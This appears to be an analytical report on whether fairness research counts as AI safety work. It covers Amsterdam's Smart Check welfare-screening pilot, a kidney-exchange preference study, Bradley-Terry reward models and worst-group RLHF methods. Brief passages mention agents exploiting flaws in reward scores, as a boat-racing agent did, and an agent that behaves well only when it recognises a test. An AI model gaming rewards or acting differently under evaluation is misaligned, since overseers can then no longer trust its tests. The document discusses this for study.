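In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. Another (1 − p)N don't reoffend, and the tool wrongly rates (1 − p)N × FPR of those high risk. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong high-risk ratings to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

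(1 − p)N × FPR = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the tool rates 325 of the 500 people who reoffend as high-risk. Those 325 are 60% of its high-risk ratings, so it also gives that rating to about 217 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.43. In a group with a base rate of 0.4, it rates 260 of the 400 who reoffend as high-risk, along with about 173 of the 600 who don't, a false positive rate of about 0.29.

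In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed, Northpointe could not have kept its high-risk ratings equally reliable for both groups while also equalising both kinds of error.

It could have equalised false positives alone. In the example, a tool can have a PPV of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups if it misses 55% of reoffenders in the first group and 32.5% in the second. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it says that reducing bias by one measure is "mathematically guaranteed" to increase it by another. The identity rules out equality on every measure at once, but a badly biased model can still improve on several.

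The conflict in Chouldechova's result disappears if the groups have equal base rates. It also disappears if the tool never wrongly rates anyone high risk, because PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero for every group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for probability scores, without any cut-off between high and low risk. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, so that of the people it gives a 30% risk, 30% reoffend whichever group they belong to. The average score of people who don't reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and a score that nearly meets all three must come close to one of those cases.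 The proof also applies to people who assign risks by judgement, so Amsterdam could not have avoided the conflict by leaving the assessments to caseworkers.

The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were investigation worthy, so the conflict did arise in Amsterdam. But these base rates depended on officials' labels, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation. If officials judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference came from errors in the records. Better records would then have reduced the conflict without anyone having to choose between values.

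### Closing the gap on old applications

To reduce the bias against applicants with a migration background, the developers reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to their sound ones, and did the reverse for people with Western nationalities.

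Suppose the records contain 100 applications from each group, and 60 of the non-Western applications and 40 of the Western ones are faulty. If each faulty non-Western application counts as 0.83 of a case and each faulty Western one as 1.25, both groups appear to have about 50 faulty applications. A model trained on these weighted records is less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. The weighting doesn't directly require wrong flags to be spread evenly between the groups, so the developers had to check afterwards whether they were.

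After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share on the earlier applications. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

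The improvement came with a substantially larger gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also worsened the disparity for full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city hadn't noticed because it never checked whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

Nearly 1,600 new applications went through Smart Check between the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that most of the earlier biases had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

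Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes the final evaluation more favourably. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about performance is hard to check. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city no longer had a comparison for its analysis of bias. According to the Pulitzer Center article, however, a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model.

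The gap between women and men can plausibly be called "inconclusive". If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The difference of 3.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 7 points. The true figures may be different, but a pilot of this size could easily produce such a gap by chance, and it is also too small to show that the model was fair.

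The city ended the project because of that uncertainty. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council backed him the following April. Caseworkers took over again, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this also meant choosing a biased process, since the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly investigated more women and Dutch nationals.

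Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It warned that the figure was rough because existing staff had done much of the work. Britain's entire Fairness Innovation Challenge cost about as much. A count of research grants would miss Smart Check because the city built it in-house. Even if an analyst found the money, not all of it would count as fairness research, since much of it presumably paid for an ordinary fraud-detection model.

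### Who specified the values, and how many of them

Amsterdam's choice of fairness measure supports the view that mitigating bias means specifying values. Officials could not have determined from data alone whether to spread needless investigations evenly or to make a flag equally reliable for everyone. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

However, the officials made that choice themselves, on administrative and moral grounds, and the technical work began only afterwards. The Emerging Technology Observatory's rule would count only that later work. The rule is hard to apply to the impossibility proofs, which neither defend a fairness standard nor build one into a system. They show that some sets of requirements are contradictory, which is useful to anyone specifying a system. NSF invited proofs of this kind in its fairness programme, and an analyst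 using the broad definition has a good case for counting them. The case is weaker under the narrow definition, because these theorems concern error rates and risk scores in groups with different base rates, and conflicts between an agent's instructions would need separate proofs.

The chosen measure also covered only a small part of what people in Amsterdam disagreed about. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for the project to end. It said only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and considered it disproportionate to screen everyone with an algorithm to find them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He also doubted that a city should judge people by data about the past behaviour of others.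 Equalising the false positive share does not address any of these objections. A grant to "make welfare screening fair" may therefore fund work on one value judgement after somebody else has made the larger ones, such as whether to screen everyone with an algorithm.

### A fairness result that did not carry over

The pilot is useful evidence for people who would leave fairness grants out of a safety total. Smart Check did the same job in the same city before and during the pilot, yet its developers couldn't rely on a fairness result from earlier applications. They can reasonably ask how much anyone could learn from such a result about an agent that does thousands of different tasks.

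The choice of measure may explain part of the difficulty. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group, with false positive rates of 30% and 25%. If only 10% of each group files a faulty application in live use and those two rates stay the same, the model wrongly flags 27% of the first group and 22.5% of the second. The first group then faces a fifth more needless investigations, even though the model hasn't changed.

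Amsterdam's data had changed in a similar way. More than half of the training cases were investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports thinks this difference explains why the model flagged too many people, and that a higher cut-off would have fixed it. The difference doesn't explain the reversed bias. The arithmetic above would have hurt non-Dutch applicants, who had the higher recorded base rate, but the pilot found more wrong flags among Dutch applicants. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the new applicants may have differed in some other way, or the reversal may have been partly due to chance.

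Supporters of counting fairness grants can reply that failure under changed conditions is a central problem in AI safety. A system that passes its tests but fails in use is dangerous whether it screens welfare claims or runs a power grid. If Amsterdam had listed the conditions under which its fairness result would hold, as NSF required of applicants to its safety programme, the developers would have had to work out how a lower base rate would affect their chosen measure before trying the model on real applicants.

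Amsterdam's experience is a good reason for AI safety totals to include research on why fairness results fail to carry over to new data, such as the University of Texas at Dallas project on keeping loan models fair as data shift. It is a much weaker reason to include projects that only close a gap on one set of records. Amsterdam found its problem by running a monitored pilot, which is sound practice for any AI system but hardly a contribution from fairness research.

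The cause of the failure also matters. Smart Check's developers could have looked for it in the applications, the weights and the cut-off, but correcting for a different mix of applicants would not help with an agent that behaves well only because it recognises a test. An analyst using the narrow definition would therefore need more than the words "distribution shift" (a change in the data a system receives) in a fairness abstract to count the grant as safety research. A proposal to test a correction on later years and other cities is a better candidate than one that reports closing a single gap, but it should also explain how the method would work on systems more general than a welfare score.

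## Kidney exchange: learning priorities from pairwise human choices

Amsterdam's officials chose a fairness measure themselves and built it into a model. Researchers can instead show people pairs of cases, ask which should come first, and infer the priorities from the answers. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to patients who need a kidney. Its statistical model is also the standard one for training language models on human preferences, so the study is a good test of the claim that fairness and alignment research share methods.

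### How a kidney exchange works

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give them one but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade. If David's wife can donate to Emma, and Emma's brother can donate to David, both patients get a kidney. Surgeons perform all the transplants in such a cycle at the same time, so no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. This limits most cycles to two, three or four pairs.

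Finding the trades that produce the most transplants is a very hard computing problem, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms. Different sets of trades may produce the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, and two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can trade with either of the other two, but not both, so one patient has to wait. A standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. Most real exchanges also give some patients extra weight, but committees often set these weights ad hoc and without much explanation. Freedman and colleagues wanted to base the weights on what people think is right.

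### From survey answers to weights

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Having dependents came fourth with only 18 mentions, so the researchers kept the first three. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count.

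The second survey gave each attribute two values, which made eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. Each of 289 new participants chose which patient should get a single kidney in every pair, for a total of 8,092 choices.

To turn the choices into weights, they used the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every option has a positive weight w, and that the chance of someone choosing A over B is

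P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If A has a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.25, the chance that A is chosen over B is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Doubling both weights doesn't change this chance. Only their ratio matters, so the researchers could set the highest weight to 1. They then looked for the weights that made the observed choices most likely. The fit is rarely exact. In their illustration, people choose a over b 63% of the time, a over c 72% and b over c 58%, and the best-fitting weights give 64%, 71% and 59%.

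| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one drink a month | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | five drinks a day | healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | one drink a month | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
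| 70 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | five drinks a day | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Participants held heavy drinking against a patient more than a past cancer.

### What changed in simulation

The researchers used the weights only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total weight among those that reach that number. They refused to give up a transplant to favor a preferred patient because the survey had no question about whether, say, two patients with the top profile should come before three with a lower-ranked one.

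They ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The algorithm matched about 61.7% of all pairs with or without the weights. Without them, it matched every profile at about that rate, but with them it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the change was in pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

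The sizes of the weights, and not just their order, could have affected the matches. By the weights in the table, one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile (1.003 together) outweigh two with the second profile (0.472). Freedman and colleagues tried evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, which keep the same order but reverse that result, and the simulated matches hardly changed. Ranking the profiles by the share of comparisons each won also gives the same order, so the researchers could have got much the same result without the Bradley-Terry model.

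The study also isn't bias mitigation in the usual sense. Patients aged 30 and 70 had about equal chances before the researchers added the weights and unequal chances afterwards, so a fairness metric comparing age groups would show a worse result. The researchers were specifying values, and their participants valued helping the young. An analyst using the Federation of American Scientists' definition of fairness research would find the study hard to classify.

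### The same formula in a reward model

Weights in the Bradley-Terry model must be positive, which is inconvenient for a neural network that can output any number. Replacing each weight w with exp(r), where r can be any number, solves this:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Weights of 1 and 0.25 become scores of 0 and about −1.39, and the chance is still 0.8.

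To train a model on choices, a developer needs a loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose. If the model assigned A a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the person chose A and 1.61 if they chose B. Minimising the sum of the losses over all comparisons is the same as making the observed choices as likely as possible, which is how Freedman and colleagues found their weights.

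A reward model for a chatbot calculates r from a prompt and a response, so its loss for each comparison is

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))]

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives an equivalent objective, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry version the canonical way to build a reward model.

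The historical source is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict rewards that would explain these choices, and the agent learned to earn the predicted rewards. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This changes a predicted 0.8 chance of someone picking a particular clip to 0.77.

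They credit the formula to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Freedman and colleagues ran their surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, around the time Christiano's paper appeared, and they don't cite it. The two groups seem to have taken the formula from statistics independently.

### Other ways to ask people what is fair

Two other lines of fairness research rely on comparisons. One began with *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which proposed that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. The paper assumes a metric that measures the distance between any two people for the task at hand. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This protects each person, whereas Amsterdam's measure only compared groups. Somebody has to supply the distances, and Dwork and colleagues suggest that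 a regulator might impose them or a civil rights organisation might propose them. They want the distances to be public.

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) gets the distances between people from a fair-minded person called an arbiter. The arbiter mostly answers easy questions, such as whether applicant A is more like B or more like C, and occasionally gives a distance as a number. These answers are used to work out each person's distance from a reference person. If X is 0.3 from that person and Y is 0.5, then X and Y must be at least 0.2 apart, so a lender meets the fairness requirement by keeping their chances of approval within 20 percentage points of each other.

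Ilvento guarantees that the method never overstates a distance by more than a small chosen error, but it may understate one. Two applicants who are both 0.3 from the reference person could be identical or 0.6 apart, and the lender would have to treat them the same. Adding reference people helps. The main results also require an arbiter who is consistent and never changes her mind, or several arbiters who agree on everything. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) suggests that it may be easier to infer distances from judgements people have already made, such as how likely defendants are to reoffend.

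*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) uses no metric and lets people contradict themselves and each other. For each pair, a person can require that A and B be treated equally, that A do at least as well as B, or the reverse, or can set no rule. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model that keeps violations of these rules below a limit. The researchers prove that it comes close to the best possible accuracy if it has a good solver for ordinary classification problems. With enough data and answers, the results also carry over to new cases from the same population. That guarantee would not have covered Amsterdam's pilot if its applicants differed from earlier ones.

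In a small study, 43 students each judged 50 pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The best model without fairness rules was wrong 32% of the time. Models could satisfy some students' rules with little loss of accuracy, while other students' rules pushed accuracy towards that of random guessing. The number of rules didn't fully explain the difference. Among students who set about 16 rules each, the models' error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points.

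In the other line of research, people compare whole models. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020) extend earlier work on choosing performance measures, such as *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*. They show someone two classifiers and ask which is better. They use the answers to infer how much the person cares about each kind of error and about gaps between groups, and how the person weighs errors against gaps.

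Suppose an official judges a model by the score (1 − λ) × error + λ × gap, where lower is better and λ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. One model has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.23 and a gap of 0.02. An official who prefers the second must have a λ above 3/11, or about 0.27. If each further question halves the remaining range, ten answers narrow λ to a range about a thousandth wide. With more groups and kinds of error, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights.

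Hiranandani and colleagues can guarantee recovering a metric close to the person's own if that metric has this form. They also suggest deploying two models and treating the one that users engage with more as preferred. That could bring back the proxy problem from the health-care case, because people may engage more with an unfair system.

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) returns to comparisons of individuals and examines how far a model's scores must move when a community changes its standard. If two people score 0 and 0.4, and the community now accepts a gap of at most 0.1, the smallest possible change moves each score 0.15 toward the other.

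### What the shared formula proves

Freedman's is the only one of these fairness studies that fits Bradley-Terry weights. Ilvento sorts people by distance, Jung and colleagues impose rules on a classifier, and Hiranandani and colleagues search by repeated halving. Shah comes closer in one part of the analysis, modelling people's answers with a logistic curve, which is the form the Bradley-Terry formula takes when its weights are written as exponentials. All these researchers share with preference learning the idea that people can often compare cases more easily than they can state a rule, a real overlap but a looser one than shared mathematics.

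Even an identical formula is weak evidence that two fields are working on the same problem. Bradley and Terry published their formula decades before either field took shape, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings used in chess. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reused the kidney data with a model that economists had developed to study car prices, but sharing a model does not make research on car prices medical research.

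The kidney study was also much simpler than training a chatbot. Every participant judged every pair of the eight profiles, so the researchers never had to guess how people would rank a profile they hadn't seen. A reward model has to score text that nobody has compared with anything, and an agent trained on those scores may exploit mistakes in them, much as the boat-racing agent exploited its points. Christiano and colleagues found that they could stop their agents from doing this by collecting new comparisons throughout training. The kidney researchers didn't face this problem because their matching algorithm couldn't create new patient profiles.

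Supporters of counting fairness grants can reply that the two kinds of research share a formula and some problems, including whose choices to use. Freedman and colleagues used online workers and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons. Jung and colleagues used students and admit that they should ideally have asked people the score affects. Chatbot developers face the same decision, and the formula doesn't help them make it. A predicted 0.8 chance of choosing A could mean that 80% of people always choose A, or that everyone chooses A 80% of the time.

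People also change their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave participants the same kidney choices on ten occasions over two weeks, with the patients and their features in a different order. The answers were unstable enough that the paper warns AI tools built on such answers may not match people's values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) presents the same difficulty as a problem for AI alignment. Someone who picks patient A on Monday and patient B on Friday may have been careless or may have changed their mind, and fitting a reward model to both answers doesn't show which.

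Freedman and colleagues warn that weights of 1 and 0.236 show only how reliably people choose one patient over the other, not that saving the first is four times as important. This may be the most useful lesson for preference learning. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a typing error, and 99 in 100 prefer a harmless answer to a dangerous one. The formula gives both pairs the same difference in reward. This distortion hardly mattered in the kidney simulations, because the results depended almost entirely on the order of the profiles. It could matter a great deal for an agent that accepts a small risk of a very bad outcome in return for a likely small gain.

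The claim of shared methods therefore holds for research on how to collect, combine and interpret people's choices, but not for fairness research in general. Under the narrow definition, there is a reasonable case for counting a grant to study unstable moral judgements as AI safety spending if the researchers also test their methods on open-ended text, but not for counting a grant to estimate weights for another eight kinds of patient.

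### Who paid for this research

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge three NSF grants: IIS-1527434, IIS-1814056 and IIS-1846237. NSF award numbers begin with the year of the proposal, so all three predate the first Fairness in AI call, in 2019. They also had private funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. An analyst who chose funders by their interest in AI safety, as McAleese mostly did, might count part of the kidney study's private funding and none of the public.

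Jung and colleagues also acknowledge three NSF grants. One, FAI-1939606, appears from its prefix to belong to the Fairness in AI programme. *Fairness Through Awareness* had five authors, two of them supported by NSERC, a Canadian public research funder. Ilvento acknowledges Microsoft Research and a private fellowship but no public grant. Most of Christiano's co-authors worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, so the paper that brought the formula into AI safety came largely from companies.

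An acknowledgement doesn't show how much of a grant went to one paper, and the same grant may be listed in several papers. An analyst who finds a grant in an acknowledgement should therefore look up its aims and count its money once.

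## Language models trained on the preferences of unequal groups

Freedman and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the answers of all their participants, and chatbot developers often fit one reward model to the choices of all their raters. When the raters disagree, the reward model tends to favor the larger group's preferences. Since 2024 several teams have tried to correct this by judging a model by how well it serves the group it serves worst, a rule fairness researchers were already using. This is the closest any case so far has brought a fairness idea to the training of general language models.

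### How one reward model pools disagreement

Suppose 80% of raters choose answer x over answer y nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose x one time in ten. If everyone judges equally often, x wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the comparisons. A single reward model trained on these comparisons would score x above y by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. This gap matches neither group's preferences, since a model trained only on the majority would score x higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, and one trained only on the minority would score y higher by the same amount.

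Training then makes the result more lopsided. A model that maximises the fitted reward gives x every time, although x won only 74% of comparisons. Developers soften this with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If that model gave x and y equally often, the trained model would give x 74% of the time with a penalty of strength 1, but more than 99.99% of the time with a penalty of strength 0.1, so the minority would almost never see the answer it prefers.

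*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proved that the mismatch between a single reward model and a group's own preferences has a minimum size, which grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more unusual. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model against a reward model.) The paper calls this an impossibility result, though it amounts to saying that one set of scores can't match two groups that disagree. In its experiments, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the two groups had equal numbers of raters. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than chance.

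*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also attributes the poor treatment of minority groups to averaging preferences. It uses controlled preference data and changes only the reward-learning stage, so its results can't show how much harm averaging does in a finished chatbot.

Pooling isn't always a mistake. If x declines to explain how to build a bomb and y explains it, most people would want the model to follow the preference of the 80%.

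### The worst-served group in fairness research

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) begins with speech recognisers that work well on average but badly for people with minority accents. Those people may stop using the product, which leaves its developer with even less data on them. The researchers proposed minimising the model's loss on the worst-served group, following the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

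They assumed that developers don't know who belongs to which group. Their method therefore ignores examples where the model's loss is below a threshold and squares the excess loss on the rest. With a threshold of 1, a loss of 2 counts as 1 and a loss of 3 counts as 4. A group that the model serves badly will have many high losses, so it gets more weight even though nobody has identified it.

The researchers tested this on tiny language models that predicted each word from the one before. They trained the models on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, then had online workers copy tweets using the resulting autocomplete. They used 1,000 workers' ratings to simulate how users would join and leave. Median satisfaction among users typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. The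 researchers considered the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) assumed that the groups are known and used larger networks. One task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Of the 162,770 training photographs, only 1,387 showed blond men. With ordinary training, the network classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly on average, but only 41.1% in the worst group. Minimising the worst group's loss made no difference at first, because the network already fitted its training photographs perfectly, leaving almost no loss to reduce. When the researchers also penalised large parameters heavily, accuracy in the worst group rose to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell by about one point.

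The paper's other tasks involved birds on misleading backgrounds and pairs of sentences containing words like "never". A group here can be any kind of case that a model tends to get wrong, whether or not it consists of people. An analyst using the Federation of American Scientists' categories might well classify the paper as robustness research.

### Applying the rule to chatbots

Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm starts with a record of each rater's choices and the number of groups, which the developer sets in advance.

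1. For each rater, calculate how probable each group's reward model makes that person's choices, and put the rater in the group whose model does best. If one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their product is 0.336. A model that gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 gets only 0.06.
2. Retrain each group's reward model on the choices of its own raters.
3. Repeat these two steps until the groups settle.
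4. Have the language model answer prompts, score the answers with every reward model, and find the group with the lowest average score.
5. Adjust the language model to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Then return to step 4.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences were compatible.

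The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated raters from three pairs of groups with different preferences, and the algorithm had assigned every rater to the correct group by the fourth round. The trained models then answered 50 prompts, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, judged by group A's preferences and then by group B's.

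| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, equal numbers | Single reward model, ten A to one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned from equal numbers of raters, so the middle column is the like-for-like comparison. Compared with that column, group B gains 8 points in the first pair and only 2 to 3 in the others. MaxMin-RLHF looks very good for group B when compared with the last column, but that comparison is not like-for-like. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gains of 2 to 3 points could easily be chance.

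In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. They name the rater's group in the prompt, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently. At each step, their algorithm draws a comparison and raises the weight of the rater's group according to the model's loss on that comparison. It then updates the model in proportion to the new weight, so groups that the model has served badly have more influence on training.

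The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained the model to prefer each country's most popular answer to another answer chosen at random. Averaged over five runs, the method produced lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the same training without group weights, and a smaller gap between countries. The researchers say it offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. The set-up also treats each country as having a single preference, so an answer that 51% of Egyptians chose would count as Egypt's.

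Ramesh and colleagues cite Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, which updates its weights in nearly the same way as theirs, so here a method did pass from fairness research to language models. The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF also came from fairness research is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues credit the egalitarian rule in the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice and cite neither Hashimoto's paper nor Sagawa's, so they seem to have reached a similar rule separately.

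Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, which can complicate grant searches because the same letters stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a general training method in which a "group" is a set of a model's own answers to one prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts that general method to people with different preferences, which makes the two easier to confuse.

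### What later researchers changed

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, so a small group's model has little training data. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from a minority, its reward model is trained on only 100. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% before it came close to treating both groups equally.

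Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's choices to learn features that all groups care about, then learns how much weight each group gives them. They tested it on film reviews and school maths problems. For the maths problems, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted long, step-by-step explanations. The table shows how well the answers satisfied the minority, on a scale where training with the true preferences scores about 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths.

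| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF for small minorities in both tasks, but worse in maths once the minority reached 15%. The correction therefore matters most for small minorities, the groups that the worst-group rule should especially help.

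In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give people different answers depending on the groups they belong to. The groups may overlap, so one person can count as young, a parent and a coffee expert. They tested the idea on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. For each of six groups, they divided the satisfaction the group would have got from its best fixed mix of coffees by the satisfaction it actually got. A result of 1 means the two were equal, and higher results are worse.

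For the worst-served group, their method scored 1.08 on average, where lower is better. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, and a method that learned one mix for everybody scored 1.28, so learning from pooled preferences served this group worse than choosing at random. Separate answers help less when one decision affects everyone, such as when an agent writes a company's only leave policy.

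Other researchers have used the worst-group rule as a target or a measure. *APPA* (2026), on training models with preference data from several groups, reports the lowest group's score beside the average. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as one of two commonly used approaches to diverse preferences, though it finds practical limitations in both. Mukherjee and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF the "de-facto framework" for fairness between groups, but they cite two research papers for this, not a deployed chatbot. Their experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Brodkey and colleagues didn't train a language model.

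### Which group is worst off?

In hair classification, a wrong answer is the same kind of mistake whichever group the photograph belongs to, but preferences have no such common unit. In the kidney study, doubling every weight left the predicted choices unchanged. On a reward model's logarithmic scale, doubling the weights is the same as adding a constant to every score. Each group's choices therefore determine the difference between its scores for x and y, but not the zero point of its scale.

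Adding a constant to the scores is harmless with one reward model, because it doesn't change which answer scores highest. It matters a lot when an algorithm compares one group's scores with another's. In the example with 80% and 20% of raters, all three rows below fit the raters' choices equally well. The rows leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Where zero lies | Majority's scores for x and y | Minority's scores for x and y | What the worst-group rule gives |
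|---|---|---|---|
| y scores zero for both groups | 2.2 and 0 | −2.2 and 0 | always y |
| Each group's scores average zero | 1.1 and −1.1 | −1.1 and 1.1 | x and y equally often |
| x scores zero for both groups | 0 and −2.2 | 0 and 2.2 | always x |

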